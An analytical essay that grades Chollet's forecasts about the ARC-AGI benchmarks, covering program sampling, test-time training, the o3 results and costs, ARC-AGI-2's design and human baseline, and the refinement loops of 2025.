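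Chollet's claim that adaptation at test time was the missing part therefore *held*, and is one of the best in his record. But the method raises a question about his other claim, that the missing part was very hard and unobvious, because test-time fine-tuning is ordinary training repeated on a small scale for every puzzle. He gave no date for solving the problem, so no forecast failed, but someone listening to him in June would hardly have expected scores above 50 per cent by the end of the year.

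He did complain that Cole's system had trained in advance on millions of computer-generated puzzles in the style of ARC, whereas a five-year-old can do well at the first attempt. He had warned about this kind of preparation when he asked how a model might reach 80 per cent.

He also called test-time fine-tuning "effectively a form of program synthesis," because it combines the network's stored procedures into one that fits the puzzle. He uses the term so broadly that both the hand-written search of 2020 and a neural network that learns at test time confirm his advice to use program synthesis, and it is hard to think of a successful solver that wouldn't.

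### Two thousand programs per puzzle

Just before the interview, two of Patel's friends, Ryan and Buck, stayed up trying to get Claude 3 Opus to solve ARC. They reported a score of 25 per cent on the public tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research and presumably the same Ryan, soon did much better with GPT-4o.

For each puzzle, he had GPT-4o write 2,048 Python programs that might turn the inputs into the outputs. He ran the programs on the demonstrations to find the ones that worked, and used the most promising to produce the answers. With this procedure, GPT-4o scored 43 per cent on the semi-private tasks, compared with 5 per cent on its own. ARC Prize published the verified result on 27 June, sixteen days after the interview.

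Patel had described a pattern that helps explain the jump. On programming tests, he said, a model may at first solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, then once in a hundred, then once in ten, and its single-attempt score rises only towards the end. Suppose GPT-4o writes a correct program for a puzzle once in a thousand tries. A single attempt nearly always fails, but with 2,048 independent attempts the chance of at least one correct program is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁴⁸, or about 87 per cent. Checking the programs against the puzzle's demonstrations then helps to identify a correct one.

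Memorized answers can't explain the result. Models could have trained on the public tasks, which were on GitHub, but Greenblatt's method scored 42 per cent on those and 43 per cent on the unpublished ones. The method didn't break Chollet's rules either. In the interview he had said that it was legitimate to give a language model a tool to run code, and that cheating meant trying to anticipate the test.

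Chollet had said that if language models could build new programs, however simple, they should be able to do ARC, since the solution to any ARC task is a simple Python program. GPT-4o had now written such programs for more than two-fifths of a set of unpublished tasks. The claim that models only fetch programs therefore *failed* within three weeks. Because GPT-4o needed so many attempts, the more careful version, that models are very poor at building new programs, *held*.

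ARC Prize was unimpressed by the idea of sampling more programs. Greenblatt had found that accuracy rose by about the same amount each time he doubled the number of programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. Going from 2,048 programs to 100 million takes between 15 and 16 doublings, so accuracy would have to rise by just under three percentage points per doubling to get from 43 to 85 per cent.

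The estimate assumes that the model and the search stay the same, and by December both had changed. Jeremy Berman used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 14 per cent on its own. He had it write a batch of programs, tested them on the demonstrations, and asked for variations on the most successful ones, repeating this over several rounds. He also kept some variety among the chosen programs so that the search would not settle too early on one wrong idea. He reached 53.6 per cent with at most 500 programs per puzzle, a quarter as many as Greenblatt used.

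### The first reasoning model

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Patel's friends had described something close to this three months earlier and had allowed a couple of years for it.

ARC Prize tested the model within a day. It scored 18 per cent on the semi-private tasks, against 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took 4.2 minutes per puzzle where Claude took about 18 seconds. Its lead over Claude was four tasks in a hundred, which could easily be luck, but its score was more than triple the 5 per cent of OpenAI's own GPT-4o. The result gave grounds for optimism that reasoning helped, though it did not clearly show that reasoning had overtaken the best base model.

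In its analysis, ARC Prize said that long chains of reasoning do let a model combine what it has learned and adapt to novelty, much as test-time fine-tuning does. But it also said that o1 had gone from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning, and predicted that systems like it would still struggle with problems that need brand new reasoning. The results matched this prediction until December.

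On 17 September ARC Prize (2024) raised the grand prize to $600,000 and said it was now more confident that existing approaches were insufficient. It took the fact that the benchmark was still unbeaten as evidence that Chollet's definition of AGI was correct. This is a mistake, because a score can't confirm or contradict a definition.

### The scores in December

ARC Prize (2024) published the final results on 6 December. The table lists them with the results of earlier tests. The private and semi-private sets differ somewhat in difficulty, so small gaps between scores on the two sets mean little.

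| System | Score | Task set | What it does for each puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | semi-private | answers directly |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | semi-private | answers directly |
| 2020 contest winner, retested | 17% | semi-private | searches chains of hand-written operations |
| o1-preview | 18% | semi-private | reasons at length, then answers |
| Greenblatt | 43% | semi-private | samples 2,048 programs from GPT-4o |
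| MIT and Cornell | 47.5% | semi-private | trains on the puzzle and also writes programs |
| Berman | 53.6% | semi-private | evolves up to 500 programs from Claude |
| the ARChitects | 53.5% | private | trains on the puzzle |
| MindsAI | 55.5% | private | trains on the puzzle |

MindsAI had the top score but kept its code secret, so the $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects. Nobody won the grand prize.

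The base models were still no better than a hand-written search program from 2020. Chollet's claim that scaling them up would not be enough for ARC held through 2024. Contestants with one weak chip did about as well as people who used the best commercial models and, by ARC Prize's estimate, a thousand times the computing power. That counts against Patel's suggestion that small models were limiting scores. The comparison is imperfect, however, because contestants could train their small models heavily on ARC-style puzzles, while Greenblatt and Berman used general models without further training.

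Scores above 50 per cent look less impressive when compared with the combined results from 2020. Every successful team that year used some form of brute-force search, and between them they solved 49 of the 100 private tasks, by ARC Prize's count. A system that scored 55.5 per cent must have solved some tasks that none of those teams did, but perhaps only six or seven.

Chollet had also predicted on launch day that any high-scoring solution would probably need to use deep learning, and language models in particular. This *held* for every entry in the table that scored above 40 per cent. He also said that the winners would be those who merged deep learning with program search. Greenblatt and Berman did roughly that, but the two best contest entries relied on test-time training. If he meant winning the grand prize, the forecast was *not testable* in 2024.

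The claim that AGI progress had stalled *held and was later overtaken*, at least as measured by ARC, and ARC Prize withdrew it in its December announcement. The best contest score rose by about 14 points between 2020 and June 2024, then by more than 21 in the next five months. Lack of interest probably explains some of the earlier stall. Most people in AI had barely heard of ARC before the prize, as *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* points out, and the number of teams went from about 265 in 2023 to 1,430 in 2024. The four years of slow progress that had struck Knoop were therefore weak evidence that ARC was hard, because few people had tried it.

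ARC Prize had also come to rate o1 more highly. In September it had said the model still followed the old approach of fitting a curve to data. In December it called o1 the biggest leap in generalization in a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019, although o1's ARC score was still 18 per cent.

Chollet's forecast looked sound halfway through the year he had allowed, when the best score on any hidden set was still about 25 points short of 80 per cent. On 20 December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported 75.7 per cent for a new OpenAI model.

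## December 2024: OpenAI's o3 passes the first ARC benchmark

OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test o3, the successor to o1, before its release, and the two organizations announced the scores together. ARC Prize ran o3 on the 100 semi-private puzzles and the 400 public evaluation puzzles, at two levels of effort that OpenAI chose. o3 made 6 attempts at each puzzle at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher level.

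| Task set | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per puzzle at $80 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $27 |
| semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

The first run cost $2,680 in total, within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit, so o3 took first place there. The second run used about 172 times as much computing power, cost $456,000 and scored above the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize. OpenAI could not claim the prize because ARC Prize was reserving it for an efficient, open-source solution.

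ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. At the lower level o3 cost more than five times as much as a person, and at the higher level about 900 times as much. With the extra attempts, o3 solved about 12 more puzzles for another $453,000, or roughly $38,000 each.

These dollar figures are rough, and the token counts are a better guide to how much work o3 did. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize used other models' prices to estimate the cost, and it has changed the price it uses twice. It first estimated that the low-effort run on the public puzzles cost $6,677. In March 2025 it switched to the price of a more expensive model, which apparently raised the estimate to $66,772. Its page still shows that number, although it has since adopted the $80 price. At the March price, the 75.7 per cent run would have cost about $20,000, twice the leaderboard's limit.

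OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75 per cent of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. The rules allowed this, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training and could not say how much it helped. Chollet said that as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated extra ARC-style puzzles. If so, o3 had not had the kind of preparation he warned about in June. An OpenAI employee added that the 300 puzzles were a tiny part of o3's training data.

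It isn't clear what OpenAI did with the puzzles. *o3*, a LessWrong post from the day of the announcement, first said that OpenAI had used them for reinforcement learning. Its author then withdrew that statement, and later withdrew the correction.

ARC training can't explain all of o3's improvement, since the model also did much better on other tests. It solved about 25 per cent of the hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, while the best earlier models solved about 2 per cent. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped create FrontierMath, had thought such a score was at least a year away, according to *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* in The Decoder.

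### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. If you show a base language model an ARC puzzle and ask for the answer, it starts with the first cell of the output grid. It has to work out the rule before writing that cell, within the fixed amount of computation it does for each token.

A reasoning model also writes one token at a time, but it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On the earlier puzzle with the L-shaped pieces, it might first try the rule that every L gains a cell at its upper right. That rule fails on the first demonstration, where the second L gains a cell at its lower left, so the model might then try the rule that each L gains its missing corner. Both rules and the failed check become part of the text the model uses to generate later tokens, while its weights stay fixed.

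Any language model can write out some reasoning when asked. Reasoning models are much better at it because developers train them on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the chains of thought that succeed. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI reports that this training helped o1 correct its own mistakes, split problems into parts and try another approach when one failed.

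The same paper compares three OpenAI models on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. GPT-4o, a base language model, was rated 808, ahead of 11 per cent of competitors. The reasoning model o1 was rated 1,673, ahead of 89 per cent, and an early version of o3 was rated 2,724, ahead of 99.8 per cent.

Chollet had criticized models that he described as finding a stored program and running it. A reasoning model differs because it can write down an idea, test it against the demonstrations and combine it with another, which gives it some way to build a procedure it did not have in memory. It is less clear whether this makes it a different kind of system.

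### Chollet's reaction

In ARC Prize's report, Chollet wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered.

In June he had said he would change his mind about language models if he saw enough cases of this. By his own description, o3 met that condition, and he changed his view of what such systems could do. Willison quotes him as writing in January 2025 that a system which passes ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence".

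Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. It failed about 34 of the 400 public puzzles even with 1,024 attempts. One of these, as Willison reads it, requires drawing lines between single blue squares and coloring blue any rectangle the lines cross.

OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, and Chollet said he was speculating. He guessed that o3 searches over possible chains of thought while it works on a puzzle. He compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go by exploring a tree of possible moves, using a neural network to judge which branches look promising. In o3, a second model would presumably judge chains of thought instead of moves. He thought such a search would explain why o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on one puzzle.

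On this account, o3 was close to what Chollet had recommended, a program search guided by deep learning. He pointed out two differences. First, o3's "programs" are instructions in ordinary language, so another model has to evaluate them, whereas a computer can run a Python program and compare the output with the demonstration. Second, he believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, while AlphaZero had learned from its own games.

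### What OpenAI's researchers said

OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese gave a simpler account, saying that the o models were still "just" large language models with added reinforcement learning towards well-defined goals, as The Decoder reported. He attributed o3's lead over o1 to more of that training.

His colleague Noam Brown later presented reasoning models as one more thing to scale. In the slides for Brown (2026), *RL for LLMs*, he attributes AI progress since 2019 mainly to scaling data and computing power. Training had become very expensive by the time reasoning models arrived, but a ChatGPT answer without reasoning still cost less than a cent, so developers could spend much more on each answer.

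Chollet drew nearly the opposite lesson, writing that o3's improvement over the GPT models "proves that architecture is everything", since giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these scores. He was probably right about GPT-4. But if McAleese was right, OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 mainly by training a language model in a new way, and "architecture" is a misleading word for what changed.

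OpenAI's work on programming contests gives some evidence about who was right. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI built an elaborate selection system around a version of o1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on 256 invented test inputs, scored the groups, and chose 50 programs to submit. The submissions earned 213 points, close to the middle of the field.

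OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, which wrote about 1,000 programs for each whole problem. OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. o3 earned 396 points, and a gold medal required about 360. While working, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of its fast one. In its paper, OpenAI says that such strategies "emerged naturally from end-to-end RL", meaning that nobody had programmed them in.

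These results don't rule out Chollet's guess for ARC, but they show that o3 could do well on hard problems with a very crude way of choosing among its attempts. The token counts from the ARC test also look more like separate attempts than like one search that goes deeper when given more computing power. On the semi-private puzzles, each attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens at both levels of effort, so the extra computing power went into more attempts of the same length.

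In the LessWrong discussion of *o3*, one contributor first assumed that o3 explored a tree of thoughts, but later passed on a rumour that it wrote many separate chains of thought and gave the most common answer. Voting over many attempts can help a lot. Suppose o3 gets a puzzle right in 30 per cent of its attempts and makes one particular mistake in 20 per cent. The right answer gets more votes than the mistake only about half the time with 6 attempts, but nearly always with 1,024. The rumour is unconfirmed, but a simple vote could account for the dozen extra puzzles without any evaluator model.

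Chollet's second difference looks even weaker. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 and a companion model, R1-Zero. The programmer antirez points out that R1-Zero reasons about as well as R1, although DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero generated its own chains of thought and learned from a reward. He also describes R1 as an ordinary language model in its basic structure. OpenAI may still have used human-written chains for o3, but R1-Zero shows that a reasoning model doesn't need them.

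### Grading the 80 per cent forecast

In June, Chollet had doubted that "an LLM" would score 80 per cent within a year. ARC Prize reported 192 days later that o3 had scored 87.5 per cent. This result disproves his forecast if o3 is a language model, but not if it is a new kind of system.

Some neutral observers took the second possibility seriously. Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that he wasn't sure o3 still counted as a language model, because it clearly did more than predict the next token.

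The wording of the forecast partly supports this reading. Patel had asked about "the biggest LLM we have in a year", and much of the conversation was about whether scale was enough. Chollet had described language models as frozen systems that do not really adapt. No one has reported a base language model coming near 80 per cent by June 2025, so the forecast held on this narrower reading.

But Chollet used the term more broadly in the same conversation, Patel's *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He called Jack Cole's system one of the "LLM approaches", even though it retrained its weights on every puzzle. o3 changes less during a test, because its weights stay fixed. If Cole's system was a language model with something added, it is hard to see why o3 wouldn't be. When Patel asked what a score of 80 per cent would mean, Chollet said he would like to see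 it from "an LLM-type model", which easily covers a language model with more training.

His condition for changing his mind supports the same conclusion, because a language model could meet that condition only if it could adapt and still be a language model.

The broader reading of the forecast is the more natural one, and on that reading it failed. The failure is milder than some people made it sound, because Chollet had said explicitly that it might happen. The run within the leaderboard's budget limit scored only 75.7 per cent, but his forecast didn't mention a budget, and on 100 puzzles chance could easily account for a gap of about four points. His caveat about training on similar puzzles doesn't make the forecast correct either, unless OpenAI did much more of that training than it disclosed.

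### Would his June statements have prepared anyone for o3?

If we accept the narrower reading, one could argue that Chollet's view predicted the breakthrough, because he had said that test-time adaptation was the missing part, and o3 adapts at test time. We can test this by asking what someone in June 2024 who believed everything he said would have guessed would happen next.

That person would have expected base language models to keep failing at ARC and some form of adaptation to work better, and both expectations were good. But that person would not have expected one of the big laboratories to train a language model further and pass the test by Christmas. When Patel said that believers in scale thought this step would be fairly straightforward, Chollet answered, "It's not a straightforward thing. It is everything."

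Chollet was right that it mattered so much. But OpenAI released the first model of this kind within three months, and within about six it had o3, which passed ARC. Patel's optimistic friends, who allowed a couple of years, were too cautious. Anyone who relied on Chollet's account would have misjudged how fast this would happen and who would do it, since he thought OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by years.

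Chollet had also called the missing part "very hard and unobvious". The claim that it was unobvious *failed*. In his December report, he mentioned that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 that his company was working on the idea. That was a year before Chollet called it unobvious, and by then Patel's friends thought it was the natural next step. The claim that it was very hard is *not testable*, because he didn't say what would count. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of each other, which suggests that the basic method was easier to find than he expected, though making it work well may still have taken much skill and money.

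His claim about mechanism was much more accurate. Test-time adaptation mattered as much as he said, and o3 is among the strongest evidence for this. He and his colleagues found more evidence the following year. *ARC Prize 2025* names the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for the puzzle it is trying to solve, as the main theme of that year's contest.

So his June view explains o3 reasonably well after the fact, but it would not have helped anyone predict it. A view can explain results and still give bad forecasts if it correctly identifies what is missing but overestimates how long people will take to supply it.

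### The o3 that customers got

The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored much lower than the one tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model solved 41 per cent of the semi-private puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium. At medium, it returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong.

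At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and failed or ran out of time on the rest. It got 82 per cent of those 37 right, a misleadingly high figure because the answers that came back first were more often correct, and the puzzles it never answered tended to be ones that weaker models also failed. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. The released model accepted images, had less computing power for each question, and was tuned for chat. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC, though it had probably seen some of the public puzzles online. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of the drop came from the lack of ARC training.

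The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* cited the drop as a reason for caution about scores from unreleased models. That caution is sensible, because outsiders could not use the December model and its score depended on the settings OpenAI chose. Readers who thought the December headlines described a product they could soon buy were misled.

The released model only slightly changes the grade for Chollet's forecast. He doubted that we would "see" a language model reach 80 per cent, and ARC Prize itself saw one do so. If he had said that no model on sale would reach 80 per cent by June 2025, he would apparently have been right. But that would have been a much more cautious forecast, and neither he nor Patel spoke about whether the model would be on sale.

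The released o3 is in one way better evidence against Chollet's earlier view than the December model was, because it was a general product with no direct ARC training and still solved about half of the semi-private puzzles. Less than a year earlier, GPT-4o, also a general product, had solved 5 per cent. Training on the 300 puzzles may have added several points or even twenty to the December model's score, but it can't account for most of what reasoning models gained.

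### From $4,560 a puzzle to about 50 cents

Many people who accepted the December score still objected to how o3 reached it. *ARC-AGI 2025*, a review of research on the benchmark, argues that spending a million dollars on computing power to solve ARC is not efficient skill acquisition. It adds that this is why contest entries must run within fixed limits on hardware and time.

The cost affects what we can infer from o3's score, even though it doesn't count against o3 under Chollet's 2019 formula. A commenter in the *o3* discussion compared ARC to chess, where Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining 200 million moves a second. The same approach failed at Go because Go has too many possible moves. The commenter suspected that ARC was more like chess, and that real scientific problems were more like Go. In that case, o3's success would be weak evidence that it can do science.

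The results at the lower level of effort counted against this worry, though it was reasonable. o3 scored 75.7 per cent with only 6 attempts at each puzzle, while Ryan Greenblatt had needed 2,048 programs from GPT-4o to reach 43 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because an attempt by o3 is much longer than a short program, but o3 was clearly trying better ideas, not just more of them. ARC Prize also reported that a large ensemble of entries to its own contest could score 81 per cent on the private set, and those entries ran on very modest hardware, so by the end of 2024 a high score on ARC-AGI-1 did not require an enormous budget.

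Prices then fell quickly. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 a puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The best o3 run had scored lower and cost almost 9,000 times as much per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about ten times Gemini's price per puzzle. In July 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

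In his December 2024 report, Chollet wrote that the cost would probably fall dramatically within months or years, and that people should plan for these abilities to compete with human work fairly soon. He deserves credit for this forecast, which proved correct for ARC puzzles.

The low price refutes the objection that language models can solve ARC puzzles only by spending absurd amounts of money on each one. But we can't tell from the price how much of the 2026 models' performance comes from earlier training on similar puzzles. The public puzzles had been online for more than six years by then, and developers had good reason to train on others like them.

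## 2025 to 2026: the second ARC benchmark and the charge of changing the standard

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after o3 passed ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), work on the new benchmark began in late 2021, when the best contest score on ARC-AGI-1 was about 21 per cent, so it was not a hurried response to o3's result.

### What the designers changed

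ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but made the rules more complex. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two steps of reasoning, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A typical example is the puzzle with the L-shaped pieces, where the solver finds the empty corner and fills it. ARC-AGI-2 tasks usually combine several rules that affect one another.

In one task, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes some coloured objects, and fits each one into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the solver places objects one after the other, and each position depends on the previous one, so no step can be skipped. Some rules change with the context. In one task, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a detail such as the colour of a shape's outline determines which side.

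The designers also used symbols whose meaning is defined within the task. In one example, small rectangles with holes act as a key, and a rectangle with two holes gives the colour for every shape with two holes. Reasoning models tried mirroring these rectangles and checking them for symmetry, but didn't treat them as symbols.

Combining rules makes blind search require much more computation. The 2020 contest winner's 142 operations can form about 20,000 chains of two, but about 8 trillion chains of six, the length needed for a task that combines three two-step rules. The designers also removed from the evaluation sets every task that anyone had solved in the 2020 contest. The 2020 winner's program scored 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 when ARC Prize retested it, and 1.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

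Better-guided search still solves some tasks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33 per cent of the public tasks in about 30 seconds of computing time per task. It searches for the program that describes each task most compactly, using built-in pattern detectors to decide what to try.

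Another change dealt with leaks from ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, which had been reused. The designers estimated that the organizers had given out about 10,000 scores on those tasks. During the 2025 contest, entrants saw only their scores on 120 semi-private tasks, and the final ranking used 120 different tasks.

### How ordinary people did

ARC Prize had results from only two people on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, and they scored 97 and 98 per cent. For ARC-AGI-2 it paid 407 people $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they got right. They worked alone at computers after a short tutorial. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and got 62 per cent right, typically taking a little over two minutes per attempt. Neither their occupations nor their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles clearly predicted how well they did, which supports the claim that the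 tasks need no special knowledge.

ARC Prize then kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two tries. Up to ten people attempted each task, so a task could qualify even if most of them failed. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) gives a human score of 100 per cent because this selection removed every task that fewer than two people had solved. No single person scored 100 per cent, and the average member of the panel scored 60 per cent.

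The announcement also gives a panel average of 64.2 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Chollet had said in June 2024 that ordinary people averaged 85 per cent. If the panel figure is right, o3 had scored almost 19 points above the average person on those tasks, even at its lower effort setting.

The two panel averages are close, so ARC Prize has some basis for saying that ARC-AGI-2 is about as easy for people as ARC-AGI-1. But people take much longer to solve ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an average of about 30 seconds per ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds per ARC-AGI-2 task, although Chollet and colleagues gave 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

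### The forecast for o3

In ARC Prize's December 2024 post on o3, Chollet also forecast how the model would do on ARC-AGI-2, which was still unfinished. He wrote that early data suggested the benchmark would still be a significant challenge for o3, "potentially reducing its score to under 30% even at high compute". He thought a smart person would still score over 95 per cent with no training.

By launch day ARC Prize had a more precise estimate, based on ARC-AGI-1 tasks that it had carried over into the new benchmark. It expected the December version of o3 to score about 4 per cent at the lower effort setting. It thought o3 might reach 15 to 20 per cent at the higher setting, which would cost thousands of dollars per task.

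The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 3.0 per cent on the semi-private tasks at its medium setting, so the forecast held. The evidence for the phrase "even at high compute" is an estimate by ARC Prize, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had demonstrated in December.

A score of 3 per cent is three or four tasks out of 120, and the 2020 program's 1.6 per cent is about two. Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5 per cent as mostly noise, so this benchmark could not reliably distinguish the released o3 from a hand-written search program almost five years older.

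But this forecast was easy to get right, because ARC Prize was still choosing the tasks and designed new ones around weaknesses it had found in reasoning models. The result does establish that it was still possible to write grid puzzles that ordinary people can solve and o3 almost never can, which was not obvious after o3's scores in December.

Chollet's forecast about smart people can't be tested with the published data. At 2.3 minutes per grid, a person can attempt about 40 grids in a session, so few if any participants can have worked through all 120 tasks in a set.

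### From 3 per cent to 92.5

| Date | System | Score | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5, a base language model | 0% | semi-private |
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | semi-private |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the Kaggle contest | 24.03% | private |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | semi-private |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software by Poetiq | 54% | semi-private |
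| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | semi-private |
| early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | semi-private |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | semi-private |

Contest entries had to run offline on about $50 of computing power, or roughly 21 cents for each of the 240 hidden tasks. NVARC, which had trained on a lot of computer-generated practice data before the contest, spent 20 cents a task. In late 2026, Case and Danger combined NVARC with their own program and scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, far short of the 85 per cent needed for the $700,000 grand prize.

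Commercial models had no such limit, but they also became cheap. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 a task. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high at $0.96 a task. ARC Prize had spent $17 a task on its human panel, though it thought people could do the work for $2 to $5. By early 2026 a commercial model was cheaper than the panel and more accurate than its average member.

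Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Google's model reasons for longer, fell about half a task short of 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. It reached this score about 11 months after the benchmark came out. ARC-AGI-1 had been out for five years and one month, more than five times as long, when o3 passed it.

The comparison makes ARC-AGI-2 look weaker than it was. For most of those five years, few people worked on ARC-AGI-1 and no reasoning models existed. Measured from September 2024, when the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out, ARC-AGI-1 lasted three months and ARC-AGI-2 lasted 17, so ARC-AGI-2 was clearly the harder test for reasoning models. The big companies also took ARC-AGI-2 seriously from the start, which they had not done with ARC-AGI-1. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were all reporting ARC scores when they released models.

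The designers did not say when they expected ARC-AGI-2 to be beaten. In December 2024 they spoke of building "enduring" benchmarks, which most people would take to mean longer than 11 months, but the word is too vague to grade. They were more specific about method. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page says that log-linear scaling, in which each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of points, "is insufficient to beat ARC-AGI-2". It adds that better efficiency would require new test-time methods or new kinds of AI system.

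Whether that was right is *not testable*, because the companies have not published enough about what they changed. One clue comes from a broad set of tests other than ARC, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro used about as many tokens as its predecessor and scored much higher. *Gemini Takes the Lead* infers that the gains came mostly from a better model and to a lesser extent from more computation per question. If the same is true of ARC-AGI-2, then better training accounted for much of the improvement, and readers of the launch announcement would have looked for the breakthrough in the wrong place.

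ARC Prize had changed its assessment by December 2025. In its review of the year's results, ARC Prize (2025) said that for accuracy, the remaining gap to the grand prize was "now primarily bottlenecked by engineering". It thought that closing the gap in efficiency would still take new science. The statement about accuracy *held*, as Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent within about two months. But it is hard to reconcile with what ARC Prize said when it introduced the benchmark in March 2025, which was that AGI still needed new ideas and that ARC-AGI-2 would inspire them.

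Whether the statement about efficiency held up depends on how efficiency is measured. Nobody had won the grand prize by October 2026, so the statement fits the results under the contest's limits. But in March 2025 ARC Prize chose cost per task as its measure of efficiency, and by that measure commercial models overtook the human panel within a few months of the December review.

### How a refinement loop works

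In the same review, Knoop called 2025 the year of the refinement loop. The puzzle with the L-shaped pieces shows how such a loop works.

A language model first writes a short program as a guess. Suppose the program adds a cell at the upper right of each L. The software around the model, called a harness, runs the program on both demonstrations and compares the results with the correct outputs. The only errors are three empty cells that should contain a 1. The harness sends the program and the list of errors back to the model with a prompt for a better version. The missing cells are always the fourth corner of a square, so the model rewrites the program to fill whichever corner is empty. The new results match both demonstrations, so the loop stops and the harness runs the program on the test grid.

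Each attempt in a loop builds on an earlier one, unlike most of the programs in Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 experiment. This matters most when a task combines several rules. Suppose a task has three rules and the model guesses each one correctly once in 20 tries. It will guess all three correctly in the same attempt once in 8,000 tries. If the model can tell from its errors when one rule is right, it can fix the rules one at a time and needs about 60 tries. The advantage shrinks when the rules interact so closely that a half-right program produces a completely wrong grid.

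Jeremy Berman, who had evolved Python programs in 2024, now had the model write and revise instructions in ordinary language. Another contestant, Eric Pang, still used Python but saved useful pieces of code in a library for later puzzles. The start-up Poetiq built a loop around Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score from 31 to 54 per cent and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a task.

ARC Prize applies the term to neural networks too, including test-time training, where the loop improves the network's weights. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the contest's paper award, has only 7 million parameters and revises its answer up to 16 times. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

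CompressARC, another prize winner, is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, searching for the shortest description that reproduces the grids. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one ordinary graphics card. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. The scores are low, but on the efficiency view they may be among the year's most interesting, because any prior knowledge in the network comes from its design rather than from training on other puzzles.

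ARC Prize counts even an ordinary chain of thought as a refinement loop when the model checks and corrects itself. On one easy puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000. This definition is so broad that almost any successful method of 2025 qualifies. The term "refinement loop" fairly describes the year's methods, but it is weak support for any particular theory of what the models had been missing.

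### A model that knew the colours

*ARC Prize 2025*, the technical report on the contest, describes how Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning about a green target, which it labelled 3, and a magenta pattern, which it labelled 6. ARC uses those colours for those digits. But ARC Prize gives models the grids as lists of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours in the instructions, so the model had almost certainly learned the colours from ARC material in its training data.

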